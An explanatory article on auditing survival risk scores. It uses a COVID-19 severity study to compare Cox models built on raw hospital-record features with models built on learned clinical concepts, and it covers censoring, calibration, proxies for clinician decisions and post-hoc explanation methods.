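# Do learned clinical concepts make survival risk scores easier to audit?

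## Survival risk scores, concepts and the running example

A survival risk score is a number that expresses how soon an event, such as death or admission to intensive care, is likely to happen to a particular patient. Statisticians fit these scores to the records of earlier patients, and clinicians can use them to decide who needs close watching or who should get a scarce treatment first. Most scores are calculated from raw features, which are variables taken directly from the medical record, such as a laboratory value, a drug order or a diagnosis code. Others combine the raw features into concepts, which are named clinical states such as diabetes or shortness of breath, and then weigh the concepts to get the score. Concepts are intended to make the score easier to assess, because a clinician or an auditor (someone who has to find out whether the score deserves trust) would review a dozen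 familiar names instead of a hundred database fields.

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built both kinds of score from the same hospital records in *Learning Clinical Concepts for Predicting Risk of Progression to Severe COVID-19*, so their study is a good running example. Understanding its design requires some background in survival analysis.

### Time-to-event data and censoring

Survival analysis deals with the time until an event. Many patients are never observed to have the event, because the study ends, they move away, or they stop coming back. We know only that they had not had the event by the day of their last recorded entry. Statisticians call these patients censored. The data for each patient consist of the features at the start, a time, and a flag that marks whether that time ends at the event or at the last observation.

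Suppose ten patients test positive for a virus on the same day. One enters intensive care on day 3, two go home on day 5 and have no further records, another enters intensive care on day 8, and the remaining six are still well on day 10. What share gets through ten days without intensive care? If we count the two who went home as safe, the answer is 8 out of 10, or 80%. If we exclude them, it is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each patient for as long as they were followed. Nine of the ten got past day 3, and six of the seven still being followed got past day 8, so the estimate is 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%.

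That calculation assumes that the two who left faced the same risk as those who stayed. If they went home because they were recovering, 77% is too low. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random censoring, where leaving is unrelated to the event, from independent censoring, where those who leave are representative only within groups that share the same recorded features. Under dependent censoring, they are not representative even within those groups, because something unrecorded affects both leaving and the event. It is generally impossible to tell from the observed data which of these holds, so anyone who fits a survival model has to argue for an assumption.

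### The Cox model

Two functions describe the timing of an event. The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability that a patient has not had the event by time $t$. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) defines the hazard $h(t)$ as the instantaneous rate of the event at time $t$ among people who have not had it yet. If time is measured in days, the hazard is roughly the chance that a patient who has not had the event by this morning will have it today.

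Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, introduced the model that has long dominated the field:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\exp(X\beta)$$

$X$ is the patient's list of feature values, and $\beta$ is a matching list of weights, called the survival coefficients. $X\beta$ is the sum of each value times its weight. The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ is the same for every patient and can change over time in any way.

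An invented score has two yes-or-no features, shortness of breath with a coefficient of 0.7 and diabetes with a coefficient of 0.4. Exponentiating these coefficients gives hazard ratios of about 2.0 and 1.5. At every moment, a patient with shortness of breath has about twice the hazard of an otherwise identical patient without it, and a patient with both conditions has exp(1.1), or about three times, the hazard of a patient with neither. The baseline hazard cancels out of these comparisons because both patients share it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means a lower hazard. The model assumes that each ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. This assumption, called proportional hazards, can be false.

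A hazard ratio alone does not give a probability. Trkulja and Hrabač (2019), in *Hazard ratio*, simulate a cancer trial in which a new treatment has a hazard ratio of 0.072 against the standard one. Under proportional hazards, event-free survival with the new treatment equals survival with the standard treatment raised to the power of the hazard ratio. At three months, 88.0% of the standard group are free of progression or death, so the figure for the new treatment is $0.88^{0.072}$, or 99.1%, a gain of 11 percentage points. At ten months, only about 6% of the standard group are event-free, against about 82% with the new treatment, a gain of about 76 points. By three years, 95% of each group have progressed or died, and a plain comparison of proportions finds no difference between the treatments.

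Each event contributes one fraction to the fitting of the coefficients. Suppose three patients are still at risk, with $\exp(X\beta)$ values of 3, 1 and 1, and the first has the event. The fraction for that event is 3/5, the first patient's share of the total. The fitted $\beta$ is the one that maximizes the product of these fractions, called the partial likelihood. Censored patients count in the totals until they leave, so their follow-up still informs the fit.

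With a hundred or more features, plain fitting gives nearly all of them some weight, so the list is hard to read. *The Lasso Method for Variable Selection in the Cox Model* (Tibshirani, 1997) shortens the list by capping the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients. An equivalent version maximises the log partial likelihood minus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.005 to the penalty, and the feature stays in only if it improves the fit by more than that. The coefficients of weak features become exactly zero and the others shrink. Tibshirani's data covered 276 patients with a liver disease and 17 features. The coefficient for serum bilirubin fell only from 0.37 to 0.35, while the one for a liver enzyme fell from 0.23 to 0.09 and the one for platelet count fell from 0.08 to zero.

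The Lasso shrinks coefficients, which pulls hazard ratios towards 1. In Tibshirani's lung cancer example, both the Lasso and an older selection method kept only one feature, a rating of how well the patient functions in daily life. Its hazard ratio was 0.63 with the Lasso and 0.51 with the older method. Near-duplicate features also make the coefficients harder to interpret. If two features are identical, every way of splitting one positive weight between them gives the same value of the Lasso's objective, even if one feature gets all the weight and the other gets none. A zero therefore means that the model could do without the feature given the others on the list, though the feature may still be strongly related to the outcome.

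### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of a survival score is the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score had the event first. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which five patients die at times 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 and have risk scores of 6, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The scores order seven of the ten pairs correctly, so the C-index is 0.7. Random scores would get about 0.5. If the third patient instead leaves the study alive at time 4, nobody can tell whether that patient outlived the fourth and fifth, so those two pairs are excluded. The scores order five of the remaining eight pairs correctly, which gives a C-index of 0.625.

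The C-index measures only how well a model ranks patients. Lillelund and colleagues point out that a model that predicts every death at twice the true time still ranks the patients perfectly. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities are right. Haider and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on ten days, about three of which should be wet. One-calibration applies this to survival at a single time. It sorts patients by predicted risk, usually into ten groups, and compares the expected and observed number of events in each. D-calibration covers the whole survival curve. It takes each patient's predicted survival probability at the time their event occurred. If the curves are right, a tenth of these values lie between 0.9 and 1, another tenth between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on.

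Da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, rebuilt a model of hard-drive failure with a published C-index of 0.958. Observed failure risk exceeded the mean prediction by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and by 2.1 at 36 months. This gap may or may not matter to the owner of the drives, but no C-index could have revealed it. Many papers don't check for such gaps. In a review of 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025, Lillelund and colleagues judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims. Calibration is also the harder part of checking a Cox model. Royston and Altman (2013) note in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* that the model gives event probabilities only relative to a baseline that it leaves unspecified, so someone with only the published coefficients can rank patients but cannot compute anyone's probability.

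### Putting concepts in the middle

A concept-based score is computed in two stages. First, a separate model for each concept, called a concept classifier, uses the raw features to estimate the probability that the concept is present. Then the Cox model uses those probabilities as inputs instead of the raw features. Suppose a patient has an insulin order and a high glucose reading, and the diabetes classifier outputs a probability of 0.8. With the survival coefficient of 0.4 from the example above, diabetes adds 0.32 to this patient's score and multiplies the hazard by exp(0.32), about 1.38. The insulin order now has a concept coefficient in the diabetes classifier instead of its own survival coefficient in the Cox model.

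Machine-learning researchers call this structure a concept bottleneck model, after the 2020 paper *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues. Researchers had used versions of it to recognise faces and animals around 2009, but it fell out of favour when neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the input became more accurate. Koh and colleagues write the model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the input to concepts and $f$ maps concepts to the prediction. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the input can affect the prediction only through them. Koh and colleagues tried the model on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

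There are three ways to train the two parts, given examples with input $x$, true concepts $c$ and outcome $y$:

- Independent training fits $g$ to predict $c$ from $x$, and separately fits $f$ to predict $y$ from the true $c$. Once in use, $f$ has to work with the estimates from $g$, which it has never met before.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to predict $y$ from the estimates $g(x)$, so $f$ can adapt to the errors that $g$ makes.
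- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + w\,L_C(g(x), c)$, the error on the outcome plus $w$ times the error on the concepts. As $w$ approaches zero this becomes an ordinary model with no interest in the concepts, and as $w$ grows very large it approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method hardly affected accuracy on the knee X-rays. The typical error in the severity grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training, against 0.441 for a standard network without concepts. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy. The species was wrong 24.0% of the time with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for the standard network.

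The bottleneck is attractive because a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, the radiologist can overwrite that concept and let the model recompute the grade, which is called a concept intervention. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, as expected, because its second stage had learned from true concepts. True concept values made the predictions of a jointly trained model with a very small $w$ slightly worse, because its internal "bone spur" value corresponded poorly to real bone spurs. This mismatch can occur alongside concept leakage, in which an estimated concept carries information beyond what its name describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found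 signs of leakage in jointly trained models, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found it after sequential training as well.

None of these tasks involved censoring. In *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models*, Kirpichenko, Utkin and colleagues (2025) later put a Cox model after the concept layer of an image network and trained the two jointly. The COVID-19 score has simpler parts, which are trained one after the other.

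### Three questions that often run together

"Interpretable" can mean several things. One is that the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the model computes its score. A Cox model on raw features meets this standard almost by construction, because its score is the sum of the listed values times their listed coefficients. A two-stage model built from similarly simple parts also meets it, as long as the explanation covers both stages. An explanation that shows only the second stage is incomplete. Concepts therefore have no advantage over raw features in faithfulness.

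Whether each concept means what its name says is a separate question. A raw feature called "insulin order" records an insulin order, barring clerical mistakes, but a concept called "diabetes" is an estimate, and it might respond mostly to signs that the patient is in hospital. An explanation that reads "diabetes 0.8, coefficient 0.4" would then be faithful to the model's computation and still misleading. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that without manual review of records it is hard to tell whether their classifiers track the true conditions, and that the one for obesity may pick out patients who merely resemble obese ones. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call a concept model interpretable when its output traces back, deterministically and uniquely, to the activation of meaningful concepts. That definition is sensible,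 but it combines two requirements, that the output can be traced to the concepts and that the concepts are meaningful, and a model can meet one without the other.

An explanation is usable if it helps a person find faults or make better decisions, and neither faithfulness nor well-named concepts guarantee that. A clinician could see accurate concepts and still approve a bad score. The intervention results of Koh and colleagues are less direct evidence of usability than they seem, because a program took the corrections from stored labels and no one had to notice that a concept was wrong. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might perform better than either one alone, but add that proving it would take more careful studies with people.

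### The running example: severe COVID-19 in Pennsylvania

Zhou and colleagues used records from a large healthcare provider in Southwestern Pennsylvania, covering January 1, 2020 to January 12, 2022. Of 171,009 people who took a COVID-19 test, 40,190 tested positive. The researchers removed anyone who had been on a ventilator or in intensive care in the 30 days before their first positive test, which left 31,336 patients. Survival time is measured from that test. The event is severe COVID-19, defined as mechanical ventilation, admission to intensive care or death, whichever comes first, and 5,272 patients (16.8%) had it. Most of them (4,811) went to intensive care, 1,554 died and 1,096 needed a ventilator, with many in more than one group.

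Everyone else is censored on the day they last appear in the hospital records. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with the Cox model's assumption of independent censoring, because censoring happens at discharge and hospitals do not discharge people at random. Patients who go home are presumably doing better than those who stay. The recorded features may account for part of that difference, which would make censoring closer to independent, but nobody can verify how much of it they account for.

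The features describe where the test took place and the demographics, laboratory results, medications, vaccines, symptoms and past problems recorded by the date of the test. The data contained tens of thousands of distinct items, so the researchers kept the top 20 of each type and the top 50 laboratory tests, then added 45 features after clinicians reviewed the list. After they dropped features that hardly varied and turned categories into yes-or-no indicators, 139 features remained.

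They drew 21 concepts from a survey that asked clinicians in the provider's network what they would look for when judging a patient's risk. Five are symptoms: cough, fever, fatigue, myalgia (muscle pain) and shortness of breath. Eleven are conditions or medical history: cancer, diabetes, hyperglycemia (high blood sugar), obesity, hypertension, congestive heart failure, chronic kidney disease, lung disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a past transplant and being immunocompromised. The other five are old age, vaccination against flu, vaccination against COVID-19, and the labels "inpatient" and "outpatient", which describe where the patient was and can give a model a good deal of information.

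In concept bottleneck terms, this is sequential training, in which the concept classifiers are trained first and the Cox model is then fitted to their estimates. The data lack a complete set of true concept labels, so the classifiers learn from anchors, which are recorded items, such as a diabetes code, whose presence almost guarantees the concept.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted Cox models with a Lasso penalty to five sets of inputs:

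| Feature set | What the Cox model receives | Can raw features bypass the concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw positive anchors | The recorded anchors as they stand | There are no learned concepts |
| Learned concepts | The estimated concepts only | No |
| Learned concepts + numeric | Concepts plus numerical features such as laboratory values | Yes, the numerical ones |
| Learned concepts + all features | Concepts plus all 139 features | Yes, all of them |
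| All features | The 139 features only | There are no learned concepts |

Only the model that uses learned concepts alone is a true bottleneck. Comparing it with the model on the anchors shows what the learning step adds to the bare codes, and comparing it with the model on all 139 features shows how much the bottleneck helps or hurts. Models on the mixed sets are harder to audit because a raw feature can affect the score both through a concept and directly, and correcting the concept doesn't change the direct effect.

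The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on the training data. They divided the study period into three-month seasons and put 70% of each season's data into training and 30% into testing. For the season-by-season models, they aimed for about ten features to keep the score simple. At the end of each season they refitted everything, including the concept classifiers, and tested the models on later seasons, much as a hospital would if it updated its score regularly. They reported the C-index, one-calibration at 14 days and D-calibration, and compared their models with two earlier COVID-19 scores, Covichem and the Galloway score.

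## What an audit looks for, and what raw-feature coefficients show

The All Features model is the simplest to inspect of the five that Zhou and colleagues fitted, because it calculates the score directly from the hospital record. An auditor sees eleven recorded items, each with a hazard ratio. How much that list helps depends on what can go wrong with a clinical risk score, and current guidance on prediction models covers most of the possible problems.

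### Six faults, and where the guidance covers them

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any prediction model, whether built with regression or machine learning. A bad model can satisfy every item if its builders describe it fully. Reviewers can judge quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which contains 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The table matches six common faults to the two documents.

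| Fault | Example | TRIPOD+AI item | PROBAST+AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy for a care decision | A saline drip raises the score because it marks patients who are in hospital | 6c, treatments received | No direct question |
| Data leakage | A discharge code feeds a score meant for the day of admission | 9b, how and when researchers measured each predictor | 2.4, availability of predictors at the time of use |
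| Under-recorded condition | Most patients with obesity have no obesity code | 11, missing data; 27a, poor or unavailable inputs | 4.3, handling of missing data |
| Implausible sign | Asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia | 22, the full model | No question |
| Failure in a subgroup | The score ranks patients well overall and poorly within one group | 23a, performance in key subgroups | 4.7, suitable measures of performance |
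| Decay over time | New treatment guidelines change what a drug order means | 5b, dates of the data; 24, updating | No direct question |

Neither document has an item on the sign of a coefficient. Researchers who follow item 22 publish enough for a reader to check the signs in a regression model, but reviewers don't have to check them. The documents also have no item on why a care decision was made. A drug order that a doctor wrote an hour before the prediction passes question 2.4 because it was available in time, even if the doctor wrote it because the patient was already getting worse. Moons and colleagues use "data leakage" only for training data that get into the test data, which their question 4.5 covers, so an auditor worried about information from the future has to look under question 2.4 instead.

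In late 2026, TRIPOD+AI is the established reporting standard. It replaced the 2015 version, and the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists it as the guideline for prediction models. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) adds a tool for scoring papers against it. Reviewers are adopting PROBAST+AI more slowly. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a November review of fertility models, applied it and excluded from its pooled results any models that used information from after a pregnancy test. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), from the same month, still used the older PROBAST with some additions for machine learning. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* also kept the older version, partly because many studies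 report too little to answer the newer questions.

Poor reporting is common in COVID-19 research as well. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 studies. Machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items on average, and conventional studies met 38.1% of the items in the older TRIPOD. Both figures are low, but the gap between them means little because the two groups were scored on different checklists and all 53 studies came out before TRIPOD+AI. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care and found that 64 reported a ranking measure but only 38 reported calibration. The studies were also inconsistent in describing when the predictors became available, so an auditor often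 can't check for data leakage from the published paper alone.

### The eleven coefficients

Zhou and colleagues report these hazard ratios for the All Features model. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients.

| Raw feature | Hazard ratio | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Tested as an inpatient | 3.62 (3.31–3.97) | Place of test |
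| Dexamethasone injection | 1.91 (1.77–2.06) | Drug |
| Acetaminophen tablet, 325 mg | 1.67 (1.51–1.85) | Drug |
| Age 70 or above | 1.60 (1.49–1.72) | Demographics |
| Saline, intravenous solution | 1.35 (1.24–1.46) | Drug |
| Shortness of breath, outpatient code | 1.10 (1.01–1.19) | Diagnosis |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 1.10 (1.05–1.14) | Laboratory |
| Pantoprazole tablet, 40 mg | 1.05 (0.97–1.12) | Drug |
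| Neutrophils, relative % | 1.04 (0.99–1.09) | Laboratory |
| Saline, intravenous bolus | 1.04 (0.96–1.13) | Drug |
| Albumin | 0.98 (0.93–1.02) | Laboratory |

Suppose a 75-year-old tests positive on a hospital ward and has dexamethasone, acetaminophen and the saline solution on record. Multiplying the hazard ratios (3.62, 1.91, 1.67, 1.60 and 1.35) gives this patient about 25 times the hazard of a younger outpatient with none of these items who otherwise matches. The coefficients are faithful because anyone with the list can repeat this calculation and get the same result as the model.

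Age multiplies the hazard by only 1.6. The other four items together multiply it by about 15.6, and all of them record where the patient was or what clinicians had ordered. A 45-year-old with those four items therefore gets nearly ten times the hazard of a 75-year-old without them. Zhou and colleagues explain that hospitalised patients receive dexamethasone, acetaminophen and intravenous saline. The drugs and the place of the test each seem to partly reflect the same fact, that someone had already judged the patient ill enough for hospital care.

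These hazard ratios don't measure the drugs' effects. Acetaminophen is a common painkiller, and its hazard ratio of 1.67 is no reason to stop giving it. Dexamethasone is a steroid that reduces inflammation, and the RECOVERY trial found in 2020 that it lowers the death rate of COVID-19 patients who need oxygen. Its hazard ratio is nonetheless 1.91, because doctors give it to patients who are in danger.

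The coefficients' sizes are also hard to compare. Continuous measurements are on a normalised scale, so the 1.10 for blood urea nitrogen applies to each step on that scale, while the 1.10 for shortness of breath applies to having the code rather than not having it. An extreme urea reading could differ from a typical one by several steps.

### Why a coefficient is not an effect

A survival coefficient compares patients who match on all the other features in the model, so it can change when the list of features changes. When Zhou and colleagues added the learned concepts to the same 139 features, the hazard ratio for dexamethasone fell from 1.91 to 1.54. The concepts gave the model other ways to represent how ill the patients were, so the dexamethasone coefficient carried less of that information, though the drug was no less dangerous.

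Correlation between features can even give a feature a nonzero coefficient when, on its own, it has no association with the outcome. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* works through an old example in which exactly half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. Women die more often than men (56% against 40%), and more of them get the treatment. Within each sex, treated patients do slightly better. Among men, 38% of the treated die against 43% of the untreated, and among women, 56% against 60%. A regression on treatment alone gives treatment a coefficient of zero, but adding sex to the regression gives it a protective coefficient, an effect statisticians call suppression.

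In that example the adjusted coefficient is the more sensible one. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) gives an example of the opposite. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus noise, and another picks up only the same noise. The best linear model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the two weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, even though the second sensor contains nothing about the signal. Laboratory values could behave like this. Dehydration concentrates the blood and raises several values at once, so one of them could get a weight only because it corrects another. An auditor needs outside knowledge to tell the two cases apart, because the list of coefficients looks the same in both.

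Epidemiologists call reading a whole column of coefficients as effects the Table 2 fallacy. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named it after the table in which medical papers usually print their adjusted estimates. A regression adjusts every feature for all the others, but the right adjustments differ from one feature to the next. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains the problem through three roles a feature can play. A confounder influences both the feature of interest and the outcome, and adjusting for it removes a distortion. A mediator lies on the causal path from the feature of interest to the outcome, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. A collider is a common result of two other variables, and adjusting for it can create an association between them.

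Inpatient status can play more than one of these roles in the COVID-19 score. Old age is dangerous partly because older people become ill enough to need hospital care. The model already includes inpatient status, so its 1.60 for age probably leaves that part out. People also enter hospital for unrelated reasons, such as a broken hip. These patients didn't need severe COVID-19 to be admitted, so among inpatients a broken hip could look protective. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different feature generally requires a different model.

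Readers can make this mistake even when the researchers don't. According to Wikipedia, the French government used a paper on risk factors for death from COVID-19 to define which workers were at risk. Critics wrote that the paper wrongly implied causal interpretations of many coefficients from one model, and the researchers replied that they had made no causal claims.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known clinical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.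 If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

### Predictions that depend on clinicians

In the pneumonia data, treatment after arrival changed patients' outcomes. The drug orders in the COVID-19 score raise a different problem because they make the clinician's reaction an input to the model. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models can predict risk from such reactions without any measurements of the patient's body. It used 42,896,026 stays at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The fullest models received demographic details, admission information and the hospital's first-day charges. A charge can show that someone ordered a troponin test, which doctors use to look for a heart attack, but it doesn't show the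 result.

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. It is the C-index's counterpart for yes-or-no outcomes. The charge-based models reached AUCs of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a stay of a week or more and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. The best published models that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results, had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

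The comparison is rough, because the full-record models used 216,221 patients from two hospitals and a full 24 hours of data, while the charges stopped at midnight on the day of admission. It does show that clinicians' behaviour alone is enough for a score that most people would call good. It doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on that behaviour, since two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A test at an unusual hour also shows that somebody was worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour.

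A model that learns from orders can also mislead the doctor who placed them. In an example from the same paper, a doctor suspects a serious condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor drops the suspicion, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then look for a problem that would explain the prediction.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this dependence from data leakage. A discharge code used in a prediction made at admission is data leakage, and an auditor can find it by reconstructing which data were available then. An order that a doctor has already placed is legitimate input, but it means that the doctor had noticed something. Good performance with the order is therefore no evidence that the model would work before anyone noticed.

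Their main example is an early version of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment were excluded. Yang and colleagues warn against attributing the whole drop to clinical judgement, because excluding those predictions also changes which patients remain and how many of them develop sepsis. In a similar test of an updated version, the AUROC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dependence on clinicians varies between models, so it has to be measured for each one.

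The usefulness of the COVID-19 score depends on who uses it and when. In the cohort, 42.3% of patients tested positive as inpatients and 50.6% as outpatients. At an outpatient testing site, most people will have no recent drug orders, so the score will depend mainly on age, a diagnosis code and any available laboratory results. On a ward, much of a high score will reflect decisions staff have already made. Such a score can still help a hospital estimate how many intensive-care beds it will need next week, but it is much less useful for warning a doctor about a patient who seems fine.

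Yang and colleagues point out that deleting the drug orders and refitting the model isn't a sufficient test, because a worried clinician also measures blood pressure more often and orders more blood tests, and those features still reflect the concern. They recommend evaluating the model only on predictions made before a chosen sign that clinicians have recognized the problem, such as the first relevant test order, and then repeating the evaluation with other plausible signs.

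### What the list exposes and what it hides

The main argument for using raw features in an audit is that the drug names are readable and each term leads back to a field in the record, where an auditor can find out who fills it in, when, and for which patients. "Saline, intravenous solution" looks out of place in a list of causes of severe COVID-19, which prompts a clinician to ask why it is there. If the same order were an input to a concept called "inpatient", as the saline bolus is in the concept-based models, the clinician would see a sensible name and might not look further.

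The pneumonia case supports the same argument. In the 1990s a neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They had found the asthma pattern only through a more readable model trained on the same data, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later used a model that shows each feature's contribution as a curve, so an expert could find the asthma term and remove it.

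Coefficient signs are an imperfect check because whether a sign looks wrong depends on how the auditor interprets it. An auditor who reads coefficients as effects would flag dexamethasone's hazard ratio of 1.91, since a beneficial drug should have a ratio below 1, but one who treats the drug as a marker of severe illness would accept it. In the All Features model, every sign is plausible if the auditor treats the drugs as markers, so checking the signs alone would find nothing wrong.

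Data leakage is harder to see, because a feature's name doesn't show when it was recorded. Zhou and colleagues used features dated no later than the day of the first positive test. If a test came back positive in the morning and a doctor ordered dexamethasone that evening because of it, the order could have the same date as the test. Including that order would be leakage if the hospital calculates the score when the result arrives, but not if it calculates the score at the end of the day. An auditor would need the exact times of the orders to know how often this matters.

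Under-recorded conditions are even harder to see in the coefficients. Only 4.6% of patients in the test set had a recorded anchor for obesity, although around two in five American adults are obese according to national surveys. Only 2.3% had an anchor for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 1.8% for being immunocompromised. None of the eleven features is a chronic disease, even though the clinicians in the survey named several. These diseases may add little once the model has the other features, or their codes may be too patchy for the model to use, and the coefficients can't distinguish between the two explanations.

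The coefficients don't show subgroup failure. The C-index of the All Features model was 0.880 among outpatients and 0.717 among inpatients, a gap that can't be inferred from the hazard ratios. Decay over time also needs testing on later data, but here the drug names help the auditor choose what to test. The dexamethasone results came out in June 2020, early in a study period that ran to January 2022. A dexamethasone order from March 2020 probably indicates something different about a patient than one from March 2021, so an auditor who knows the history would test that feature first.

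### Explanations computed after fitting

Many survival models have no short list of coefficients. Random survival forests combine hundreds of decision trees, and neural networks can have millions of weights. Researchers calculate explanations for these models after fitting them, usually one patient at a time.

One such method, SurvLIME, fits a small Cox model around a single patient. Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov (2020), in *SurvLIME-Inf*, describe the steps along with a simpler variant. A program invents many patients who differ slightly from the real one and runs the complex model on each. It then looks for the Cox coefficients $b$ that best reproduce the results. In the variant, it minimises

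$$\sum_k w_k \max_t \left|\ln H(t\mid x_k) - \ln H_0(t) - b^\top x_k\right|$$

Here $x_k$ is an invented patient, $H$ is the complex model's cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over time), and $H_0$ is its baseline version. The weight $w_k$ is larger for invented patients who are closer to the real one. The resulting coefficients look like the ones in the table above, but they describe an approximation of the complex model near one patient. If the approximation is poor, they misdescribe the model, which cannot happen with a Cox model's own coefficients.

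Other methods use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Each feature gets the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends this to combinations of features with a method called SurvSHAP-IQ. It also proves that interactions appear on the survival scale even in a plain Cox model, whose formula has none.

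For example, suppose that under the All Features model a patient with none of the listed items has a 95% chance of avoiding severe disease for 14 days. Inpatient status alone lowers that chance to $0.95^{3.62}$, or 83.1%, a loss of about 12 percentage points. Dexamethasone alone lowers it to 90.7%, a loss of about 4 points. Both together lower it to 70.1%, a loss of about 25 points, which is about 9 more than the sum of the separate losses. An auditor who reads only the hazard ratios would miss how much the two items together change the probability that a clinician sees, so attribution can add something even for a transparent model.

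Feature attribution cannot reveal whether a feature is a proxy, and the common choice to account for correlations between features makes proxies harder to find. To estimate what the model would predict without a feature, an attribution method fills in plausible values for it. A method that ignores correlations when choosing those values gives zero credit to a feature the model never uses, but Langbein and colleagues show that a method that accounts for them can give an unused feature credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. Saline could then appear to drive a score that contains only inpatient status, and an auditor would look for a saline coefficient that doesn't exist.

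## Choosing concepts and learning them from incomplete records

The quality of a concept-based score depends on which concepts are chosen and how a program learns to recognise them. A classifier normally learns from examples of patients with and without a condition, but for most of the 21 concepts in the COVID-19 study, the hospital record provides reliable examples only of patients with it. A diabetes code is strong evidence of diabetes, but a missing code is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that medical records usually list the diseases doctors have found and not the ones they have ruled out, and that diabetes often goes undiagnosed.

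An ordinary classifier needs examples of patients with the condition and patients without it. Positive-unlabelled learning needs only some patients known to have the condition and a large group who may or may not have it.

### Anchors

The known positives come from anchors. *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework* (Halpern, Horng and colleagues, 2016), which brought the method to hospital records, sets two conditions for an anchor. A patient who has the anchor should almost always have the concept. Once we know whether a patient has the concept, nothing else in the record should help predict whether the anchor is there. The paper's example is the phrase "from nursing home" in a nurse's note. The phrase misses many residents because nurses can record the same fact in many other ways. This does no harm, because the classifier's job is to find the rest.

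A clinician has to choose the anchors, but this takes little time. Halpern and colleagues built 42 concepts for an emergency department, and each took about ten minutes of a physician's time.

The method can't learn a state that nobody records. Zhou and colleagues leave seven of their 21 concepts out of the published classifier results, including hypertension, cancer and chronic kidney disease, because each was recorded for fewer than 1.5% of the test patients, or at most about 140 of roughly 9,400. Hypertension is one of the most common chronic conditions in American adults, so the clinicians' list clearly included conditions that the data didn't reliably record.

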